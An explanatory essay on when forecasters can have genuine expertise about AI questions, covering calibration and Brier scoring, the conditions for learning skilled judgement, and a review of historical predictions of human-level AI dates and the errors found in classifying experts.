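# Which AI forecasting questions permit genuine expertise and which do not

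## What counts as forecasting expertise, and what the AI questions ask

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. The best-known question is when human-level AI will arrive, meaning AI that does nearly all tasks as well as people. Others are how fast AI would improve after that, how hard developers will find it to make very capable systems do what they intend, and whether AI could cause a catastrophe. AI researchers, economists, company staff and practised forecasters all offer answers, usually as a probability or a year. Most readers cannot check the reasoning behind these answers, so they defer to someone who seems to know. How much sense this makes depends on whether anyone has become good at answering the particular question. A professorship in computer science or a job at a leading AI company is weak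 evidence that someone has.

### Knowing, explaining and forecasting

The word "expertise" covers several abilities, and people often have one without the others. A machine-learning researcher knows how engineers train a language model and which methods have failed. A good commentator can explain why progress took the path it did. A skilled forecaster is right about what will happen next more often than other people. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter on the psychology of skilled judgement, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. Conversely, a skilled person may explain the skill badly, because people tend to lose sight of the separate steps as a skill becomes automatic.

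Psychologists have identified experts in different ways. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) compares two of them. Gary Klein, who studies professionals such as firefighters at work, and his colleagues mostly rely on the judgement of peers. They count a fire captain as an expert if fellow firefighters say that a fire would have spread less under that captain's command. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and his colleagues compare the professional's accuracy with that of a simple statistical formula that uses the same information. This test is harder, since an experienced clinician can do better than novices and still do worse than the formula. Peer judgement works fairly well where peers can see results. Nobody has yet seen how a forecast of human-level AI in 2040 turns out, so a researcher who calls a colleague an expert on the subject can only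 be judging the colleague's knowledge and explanations.

Under a stricter definition that draws on both tests, someone has *genuine expertise* on a class of questions if they have learned to answer them more accurately than both informed outsiders and a simple baseline.

The class of questions matters because skill at one task may not extend to a related one. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who have expertise in "hard" data such as accounts receivable but may do much worse with signs of fraud. The condition about learning excludes luck. If 1,000 people toss coins to answer ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right, which is why Larrick and Feiler require superior performance that a person can reproduce. This kind of learning also requires that forecasters find out how they did, that patterns last, or that questions break into parts forecasters can check.

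Informed outsiders are people who follow a subject without working in it. A simple baseline is a mechanical forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues", which Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes as an algorithm that automatically predicts more of the same. Random guessing is a poorer yardstick, because its success depends on which options the questioner offers. Collins, reviewing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political experts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that a random guesser could not predict a million per cent growth in GDP because no option allowed it. Collins prefers extrapolation as the standard. It can be a demanding standard for AI, because where a test score has climbed steadily for years, an expert has to forecast more accurately than someone who simply extends the line.

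### Scoring a forecast

One measure of accuracy for forecasts stated as probabilities is *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Calibration alone is a weak standard. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling rainy days from dry ones.

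The *Brier score* also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all the questions. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose Anna and Boris each answer three invented questions about the coming year:

| Question | Outcome | Anna | Squared gap | Boris | Squared gap |
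|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will any AI score above 90% on a given coding test? | Yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Will a given company release a new flagship model by July? | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Will the US Congress pass an AI law? | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.047** | | **0.273** |

Boris came closer than Anna on two questions out of three but still has a much worse score, because the scoring penalizes confident wrong answers heavily. A person who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25 and beaten him. Three questions are too few to tell us much about either forecaster's calibration. Boris said 90% twice and one of the two events occurred, which could be bad judgement or bad luck, and it would take dozens of answers to tell which.

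Squaring the error rewards forecasters for announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so announcing any other probability worsens the expected score. The second term is the same whatever the forecaster announces. It is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.05 for a 95% chance, so even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities should expect worse scores on some sets of questions than on others. Comparing people's scores is therefore fair only when they answered the same questions or when someone has corrected for difficulty. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts an easy question, whether Scotland will declare independence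 by the end of the month, with a harder one, whether Vladimir Putin will be Russia's president at the end of 2030.

### Domain experts and superforecasters

Domain experts are one of two groups whose forecasts readers might trust. A *domain expert* has professional knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a typical selection. The panel, known as LEAP, is a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The organisers looked for the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult.

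A *superforecaster* is someone with a top record on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical, in past tournaments. According to Harford, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War, and he wondered what "expert" could mean if they did. He began to collect predictions he could check. Later he and the writer Dan Gardner described a small group of skilled forecasters, whom Tetlock named superforecasters. LEAP uses the term for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or who did very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open.

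Domain experts have a claim to be heard because of what they know about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, argues that familiarity with the technology and its past puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses. It adds that the respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces at work. Company staff can claim a closer view of the newest systems. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned of a real risk that progress will outrun control, but also said that it is hard to predict how much progress will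 accelerate.

Superforecasters' scores are a better credential than any job title, so long as the new question resembles the old ones. Skill at forecasting an election next spring may not carry over to forecasting the state of AI in 2050. A domain expert who has no such record may still forecast well. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, point out that a famous pundit has little reason to enter a tournament against ordinary people, because everyone expects the pundit to win and so even winning would add nothing to the pundit's standing.

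### What the questions ask

The easiest questions to define precisely concern *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems on which developers test AI systems. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members to predict the best accuracy that any system would reach in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. The evaluation organisation METR measures a related quantity, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters can check predictions of either measure against a published number within a year or so.

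Questions about when human-level AI will arrive concern a more distant future, and they define the milestone differently. Grace and colleagues defined it in one question as the time when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and in another as the time when machines could take over every occupation. In both cases, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world and have no AI.

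*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and forecasters try to estimate its speed. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey published in 2016, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence exists. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. Both periods start from an event with no agreed date. A fast takeoff is often linked to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better successors, which in turn design even better ones.

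*Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make very capable AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. A typical question might be how likely a system would be to pursue aims nobody intended if a company used present methods to train it to be more capable than any of its staff. Answering this requires building the system and then finding out what it is really pursuing, which could be the harder job, so no fixed date can settle the question.

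Questions about catastrophe usually have a distant deadline, as in "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?", or none. Grace and colleagues set no date when they asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The organisers of a Harvard event later adapted this wording for their audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). If extinction happened, no one would be left to score the forecasts. After disempowerment, people might disagree about whether it had happened.

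The last group of questions concerns political and economic effects. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The AI Futures Project, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, invited the public to forecast AI revenue and how prominent AI would be as a public issue. Such outcomes depend on customers, employers, voters and courts as well as on what the systems can do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes society. They observe that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

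### Making a vague question resolvable

A *resolved question* is one whose outcome people know, so they can score the forecasts. For a question to be resolved, the questioner has to write *resolution criteria*, which are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding what happened. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", using the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI. Lee (2026) asks whether anyone could score this prediction in the Korean-language article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, and objects that Benaich gave no definition. Without one, two readers could look at the same systems at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether he had been right.

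*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) shows how much detail it takes to make a question about AGI precise. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standard of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Because even these terms leave room for dispute, the institute counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it has. Respondents gave the probability of that happening before 2100, and the year they would expect if it did.

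These rules leave out much of the original worry. They do not count plumbing, surgery, or a system that a company keeps for its own use. Yet Sarma and colleagues expect a new capability to appear first inside the company that developed it, and a government concerned about security would want to know about it then. The rules also shift the date. Sarma and colleagues argue that a narrower target is easier to reach, so forecasting platforms with concrete criteria probably show earlier dates than surveys with broad definitions. Extra conditions, such as a cost ceiling, push the date later.

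Settling a question by vote also changes what is being forecast, from the state of the world to the opinions of a panel. In LEAP's first round, respondents divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress according to what panelists would say in 2030. Murphy and colleagues at first reported the figure for "rapid" as the chance of a rapid-progress world. The figure can also mean the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid", and the institute reworded its report to use that meaning after outside criticism.

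Making questions about alignment difficulty precise enough to score leaves out even more of what we want to know. Forecasters can predict whether a particular monitoring method will catch a particular kind of misbehaviour in next year's tests, and we can score their predictions. But we would still not know whether the result applies to systems far more capable than next year's, which was the original question.

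### One questionnaire, many kinds of question

Murphy and colleagues note that policymakers routinely consult experts about new technologies. LEAP exists partly to serve these policymakers, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy helped fund it. Sarma and colleagues address their recommendations to US agencies, Congress and research funders, and warn that decision makers are relying on forecasting methods that are still at an early stage. Some of the hardest questions already bear on policy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that many decision makers regard AI self-improvement as a red line.

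In the surveys that reach these readers, the same people answer very different kinds of questions. Grace and colleagues' questionnaire ranged from folding laundry and playing Atari games to the automation of all labour and human extinction, though each respondent saw only some of the items. In a single round, LEAP's members forecast a year-end time horizon and whether AI will make Americans better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, reviewed a survey that covered both benchmarks and wider social effects, and cautioned that better scores may or may not lead to those effects. Published results tend to give a median for each group on every question, with the label "experts" throughout. An official who takes an electricity forecast and an extinction probability from such a survey gets two numbers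 that look equally well founded, but only the electricity forecast will ever be checked against measurements.

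## Theory: the conditions under which practice produces expertise

Cognitive scientists who studied chess masters and physicists were impressed by experts, while decision researchers who studied clinical psychologists mostly found that long experience had added little to accuracy. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributes this disagreement to the occupations each group studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, and cognitive scientists at people whose subject matter is stable. If this explanation is right, whether practice produces expertise depends on the task as well as the person.

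### Where experience pays

Kahneman and Klein summarise Shanteau's review of the evidence on expertise in different professions. The review found skill in livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they did some tasks well and others badly.

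Length of training does not explain the split, since a psychiatrist trains for much longer than a grain inspector. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, drew on this research for a list of the task features that go with good and poor performance:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
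| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each case is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
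| the problem splits into parts | the problem does not split |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

The list doesn't weight its rows, and they overlap, since a task that repeats usually provides feedback too. Weather forecasting is an exception to the first row, because meteorologists forecast rain very well even though the weather changes all the time. Still, *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) also uses features of the task to explain why experts in some fields are more skilled than in others.

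### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein explain why such features matter by adopting the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they did this, but researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they had been using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

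Recognition of this kind requires a valid cue, meaning a sign reliably related to what happens next, and enough chances to learn it. The nurses had both, because infants who are falling ill show signs, and a nurse on the ward sees many infants and soon finds out which ones were ill. Kahneman and Klein write that without such chances, a valid intuition "can only be due to a lucky accident or to magic". Even with such chances, people may fail to learn. Baseball scouts watched many players and saw how they turned out, but kept giving too much weight to a player's looks.

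Because these conditions vary from task to task, professionals are often skilled at only part of their job. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* (Waters and Gobet) gives the example of psychotherapists, who get fast, continuous feedback during a session but seldom learn whether their long-term predictions about a patient were right.

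People are poor at judging the limits of their skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together, so a little weak evidence can make people very sure if it is consistent. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Engineers and others who get clear feedback and directly bear the consequences of their mistakes seem to know their limits better. A forecaster who sounds certain about AI in 2040 has had no such correction, so that certainty is very weak evidence that the forecast is right.

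### Feedback

*Feedback* means learning, soon and unambiguously, whether a forecast was right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow knows by the following night whether it rained, and repeats this daily for years. Larrick and Feiler cite research from 1977 in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when meteorologists had given a 90% chance.

Emergency physicians get worse feedback. They see the immediate result of a treatment, but later outcomes also depend on other doctors and on the patient's behaviour, and the patients who come back are not typical of those they treated. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments *kind* if they provide plentiful and accurate feedback, and *wicked* if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of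 a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. The prompt feedback he received was misleading, because his predictions kept coming true only as a result of his carrying the infection from patient to patient on his hands.

Feedback can also mislead by leaving cases out. Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply what they learned. A personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the low scorers would have done, and hiring the same way for more years will not change that.

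When nobody can establish the right answer, researchers have to use weaker tests of judgment. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017) describes one proposal, that good judges should at least give similar answers to similar cases and different answers to different ones. This test can expose some bad judges, but passing it doesn't show that a judge is good, since a consistent astrologer could pass too.

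### How many outcomes it takes

Even perfect feedback teaches slowly when each outcome is only a yes or a no. Suppose a forecaster keeps giving 10% to a class of events that really happen 20% of the time. The number of resolved questions *N* needed to notice the mistake follows from a standard formula:

√*N* = (*a*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the rate the forecaster believes, 0.1, and *p*₁ is the true rate, 0.2. Setting *a* to 1.645 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the 10% was in fact right. Setting *b* to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the mistake. The numerator is 0.494 + 0.337, or 0.83. Dividing by 0.1 gives 8.3, and squaring that gives 69, so the forecaster needs about 70 questions. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses the same two rates with a 90% chance of detection and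 gets 102. Correcting for the fact that events come in whole numbers adds ten to either figure.

The number is large because chance can hide the difference between the two rates. In 70 questions, a 10% rate produces seven events on average and a 20% rate produces 14, but chance commonly shifts either count by about three. A weather forecaster who gives one 10% forecast a week reaches 70 in 16 months, whereas the question of when human-level AI will arrive supplies only one outcome.

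The 70 questions also have to be independent. Ten questions about ten coding tests in the same year may all depend on whether one company releases a strong model. If questions come in batches of ten and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.3, each batch counts as only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7 independent questions. The forecaster then needs about 260 questions instead of 70.

Finding out which of two people forecasts better can take longer still. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than about 0.02 to make luck an implausible explanation. But a forecaster who is off by 0.1 every time scores, on average, only 0.01 worse than one who knows the true probabilities, because the penalty is the square of the error. The threshold shrinks with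 the square root of the number of questions, so on questions close to fifty-fifty it takes about 400 to bring it down to 0.01. The paper also discusses a tournament its author won by 0.002, and concludes that the win was probably luck. In a simulated ten-question tournament in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), lucky unskilled predictors got better scores than honest, highly skilled ones.

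### Stability and chance

*Stability* means that the relation between present evidence and later outcomes stays the same long enough for people to learn it and use it. Stock pickers get excellent feedback, since they can check prices every trading day, but their task lacks stability. If a public sign showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would immediately bid up the price and the sign would stop working. Larrick and Feiler contrast predicting price changes with valuing a company, which analysts can do well from its earnings and the prices of other shares. An analyst may therefore be an expert at valuing a company and have no skill at predicting how its share price will change.

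An environment can be stable and still be full of chance. A fair roulette wheel is stable because the odds are the same on every spin. As Waters and Gobet point out, gamblers also get fast and accurate feedback, but nothing they see helps them predict the next number. Poker combines fixed odds with a great deal of luck, yet practice helps. A good player loses many hands and still comes out ahead over a year.

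Hogarth and colleagues count a noisy but stable environment as kind, because random misses tend to cancel out as cases accumulate. More cases may not help when the environment has changed. In one of their examples, a test has predicted job performance well, but then the local university lowers its admission standards and the best candidates stop applying. The manager, unaware of this, keeps relying on the old results. Change is less of a problem if it follows a pattern, as the seasons do, because people can learn the pattern from experience.

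Chance also limits how accurate anyone can be. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a 2026 blog post, discusses a 2010 study in which the errors of prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, were only 3% lower than those of simple statistical models for sports and 6% lower for film takings. Perhaps the simple models were already close to the limit. The blogger suspects that sport is unusual, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In geopolitics, where one answer is often much more likely than the other, good forecasters beat a fifty-fifty guess by a much wider margin.

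### Decomposability

*Decomposability* means that forecasters can split a question into parts, estimate and check each part separately, and combine the estimates. It helps most when the whole event is unusual but its parts are familiar. For example, a physician estimating how likely a patient is to recover after an operation might put the chance that the diagnosis is right at 90%, the chance of surviving the operation at 95%, and the chance that the treatment then works at 60%. Multiplying these gives 51%. The physician can check the first figure with a biopsy, the second against the surgeon's records, and the third against a clinical trial.

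Clinicians often go wrong when they combine separate pieces of evidence into one judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, estimating the weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike the clinicians, the formulas applied the same weights every time, though they added no medical knowledge.

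Splitting a question can also multiply errors. Suppose an answer is the product of five quantities, and a forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. If the forecaster is too optimistic by a factor of 1.5 on all five, the answer is off by a factor of about 7.6. The forecaster may also have forgotten a sixth quantity, which checking the other five will not reveal.

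Decomposability comes from Shanteau's work and is not one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. It is useful mainly because the parts may have the feedback and stability that the whole question lacks. If nobody can check the parts, splitting the question makes the reasoning easier to follow but does little to show that the answer is right.

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala applied the list to predictions of when AI will match human cognitive abilities. They found only one feature clearly favourable to expertise, which was that people expect such predictions to contain errors. The lack of feedback was the worst problem, since most experts would never learn how their predictions turned out. Other features were hard to apply. It is unclear, for instance, whether a prediction about human-level AI is about a thing or about behaviour.

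"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012) suggests that experts could improve their position by splitting the problem, calibrating models against existing data, or making interim predictions that would test their judgement. Some had done so, but a surprisingly large number had not. Interim predictions are much more common now, and forecasters can learn from them about the intermediate steps, but they still get no practice at the final inference from those steps to a date.

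Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by accumulated effort, which they call "grind", from progress by new insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if they are not directly involved, and video games tend to come out late but seldom absurdly late. Their best example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which averages the work of many engineers.

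The timing of an insight is much harder to predict. Their examples were the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics and P versus NP in computing, two famous problems that were unsolved when they wrote in 2012. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved, because they recognise this difficulty. They at least know what they have to prove, whereas if human-level AI depends on missing ideas, nobody can list them. The timing would be easier to predict if any one of several ideas would be enough, but a forecaster would have to justify that assumption.

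Many of the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain on some measure, such as operations per second. These forecasters treated AI as a problem of effort alone, often without arguing that new ideas were unnecessary. In practice, progress mixes effort and insight. Chipmakers needed a long series of inventions to keep Moore's law going, so many small insights can add up to a steady trend. Someone who extends a trend in AI is assuming that the remaining insights are small and frequent too. AI researchers know more than outsiders about what present methods cannot do, but they have hardly any scored practice at judging how many ideas are missing.

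### How far the theory reaches

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgements, which come to mind without deliberate calculation. A forecaster with an explicit model might do well without practice. Edmond Halley, for example, correctly predicted the return of a comet whose return nobody had predicted before. Simple formulas also do well where intuition does badly. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas beat human judges in 63, did about equally well in 65 and lost in eight.

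But Halley relied on laws of motion that astronomers had already checked against the planets. According to Kahneman and Klein, a statistical formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Most of these requirements are the same feedback and stability that a person needs. Larrick and Feiler make a related point about collective learning. Medical students do not have to discover every treatment by trial and error, because earlier doctors and researchers have done the testing. A forecaster who uses a model may therefore not need personal practice, but somebody must have tested the model's inputs and the way it combines them.

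Another valid objection is that conditions for learning cannot prove that nobody knows the answer. Kahneman and Klein sometimes go too far. They conclude that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible" because experts did no better at it than newspaper readers in Tetlock's research, and they ask how anyone could have foreseen a twentieth century in which Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. Waters and Gobet offer two explanations that both fit the experts' poor results. There may be few patterns to find, or experts may have had too few trials to learn the patterns that exist. Astral Codex Ten suggests that whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may involve almost no pure chance, so someone who understood AI and economics deeply enough could work out the answer.

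Even if such a person exists, the rest of us have to pick them out from other forecasters who may be just as confident and well credentialed. Armstrong and Sotala note that when large numbers of experts disagree, outsiders have no special skill at choosing between them. Readers can still weigh the arguments themselves, but then they are no longer deferring to anyone. The theory therefore gives readers a good reason not to defer to a forecaster who has had no chance to learn, but not a good reason to say that the forecast is wrong.

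Finally, forecasters might develop skill in a similar field that has better feedback and apply it to AI. Some of what makes a good forecaster seems to apply across fields. Larrick and Feiler report that people who do better on intelligence tests are less prone to overconfidence. But they also describe the lack of transfer between fields as a main finding of research on expertise. Experienced firefighters, for example, can be unprepared for a fire in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged.

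How much skill carries over to a new setting depends on how much that setting overlaps with the old one, and Hogarth and colleagues warn that people often assume by default that the two match. A superforecaster's habit of not saying 95% when the evidence supports only 70% should be useful almost anywhere. Researchers can find out what else transfers by scoring the same forecasters on AI questions that have since resolved.

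## Surveys and archives: what AI researchers have predicted since the 1950s

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for about as long as there have been computers. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass for human 30% of the time in the conversation test now named after him. Decades later, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, searched the literature systematically and built an archive of 257 predictions about AI. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the archive to test whether the dates experts predicted differed from those non-experts predicted.

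### Ninety-five dates

Only 95 of the predictions included a date for AI with human-like abilities, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer where a prediction summarised several experts' opinions. If someone had dated only a machine slightly below human level or one far above it, he kept that date unadjusted, because the archive held roughly equal numbers of each. He also had to judge whether people who used phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

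Reducing each prediction to a single year made the predictions comparable but discarded their uncertainty. A prediction of "between 2020 and 2080" would be recorded as 2050, the same as a confident prediction of 2050.

Of the 95 predicted dates, 34 were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which fits the folklore that AI is always about twenty years away. The usual explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work look relevant but too far off to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another piece of folklore, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

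Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing in the data indicated that experts added any value in estimating dates. They counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Some 34% of the expert predictions lay 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the non-expert ones, and graphs of the two groups looked almost identical. So did a graph of 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when interest in the field collapsed.

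The resemblance to failed predictions is weak evidence. Only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed by 2012, so a 1990 forecast of AI in 40 years could not yet have failed, however bad it was. And someone who predicts every year that AI is twenty years away will be wrong many times before being right, if AI arrives at all.

### The missing experts

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, noticed a worse problem with the comparison between experts and non-experts. The public dataset had no column separating the two groups. One column did contain the entry "expert authority", but it recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, with other possible entries including "causal model", "outside view" and "philosophical argument". "Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who consulted their intuition without giving reasons and non-experts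 who relied on what experts thought. The label was attached to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

As a result, some people were counted in both groups. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were each classed as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was classed as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, a journalist, as an expert. AI Impacts found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the label was related to expertise, but not closely enough for us to learn much about experts from the result.

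AI Impacts had already sorted an edited version of the data by who made each prediction. Armstrong used these groups to calculate new figures. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general intelligence, rather than AI of any kind.

| Group | Share of dates 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
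| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now differ considerably, with AGI researchers and futurists the most optimistic and people outside all three fields the most pessimistic. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead still appears in every group except "others", although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

None of this shows that any group was more accurate. AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because they know more about it, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to work on it. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The original finding couldn't have settled the matter either, because two groups can give the same dates for different reasons, and an amateur guessing the same date as an expert doesn't make the expert less likely to be right.

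### What disagreement proves

The correction does not affect Armstrong and Sotala's second argument. In their data, experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The two argued that if people with the same training and experience reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions cannot come from the training and experience.

Some arithmetic shows how much of this is right. Suppose several people forecast the years *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the mean of their forecasts is *m*, and AI arrives in year *y*. Each person's error splits into two pieces:

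*xᵢ* − *y* = (*xᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*)

Squaring this gives the square of each piece plus a cross term, 2(*xᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *y*). When we average over everyone, the cross term disappears, because the distances above the mean and below it cancel. What remains is

average of (*xᵢ* − *y*)² = (*m* − *y*)² + average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)²

Forecasters' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. The average squared error therefore cannot be smaller than the variance, which we can calculate without knowing when AI will arrive.

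Suppose half of a group predicts that AI will arrive in 2030 and the other half predicts 2080. Each prediction is 25 years from the mean of 2055, so the variance is 25², or 625. If AI arrives in 2055, everyone is wrong by 25 years. If it arrives in 2030, half the group is right and the other half is wrong by 50 years, so the average error is again 25 years. The average error is the same for any date between 2030 and 2080, and larger for any date outside that range.

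The same identity holds for probabilities and Brier scores. If half of a group gives an event a 10% chance and half gives it 90%, the group's average Brier score is 0.41 whether or not the event happens. The mean forecast of 50% contributes 0.25 and the spread contributes 0.16. The group's average score would have been better if everyone had answered 50%.

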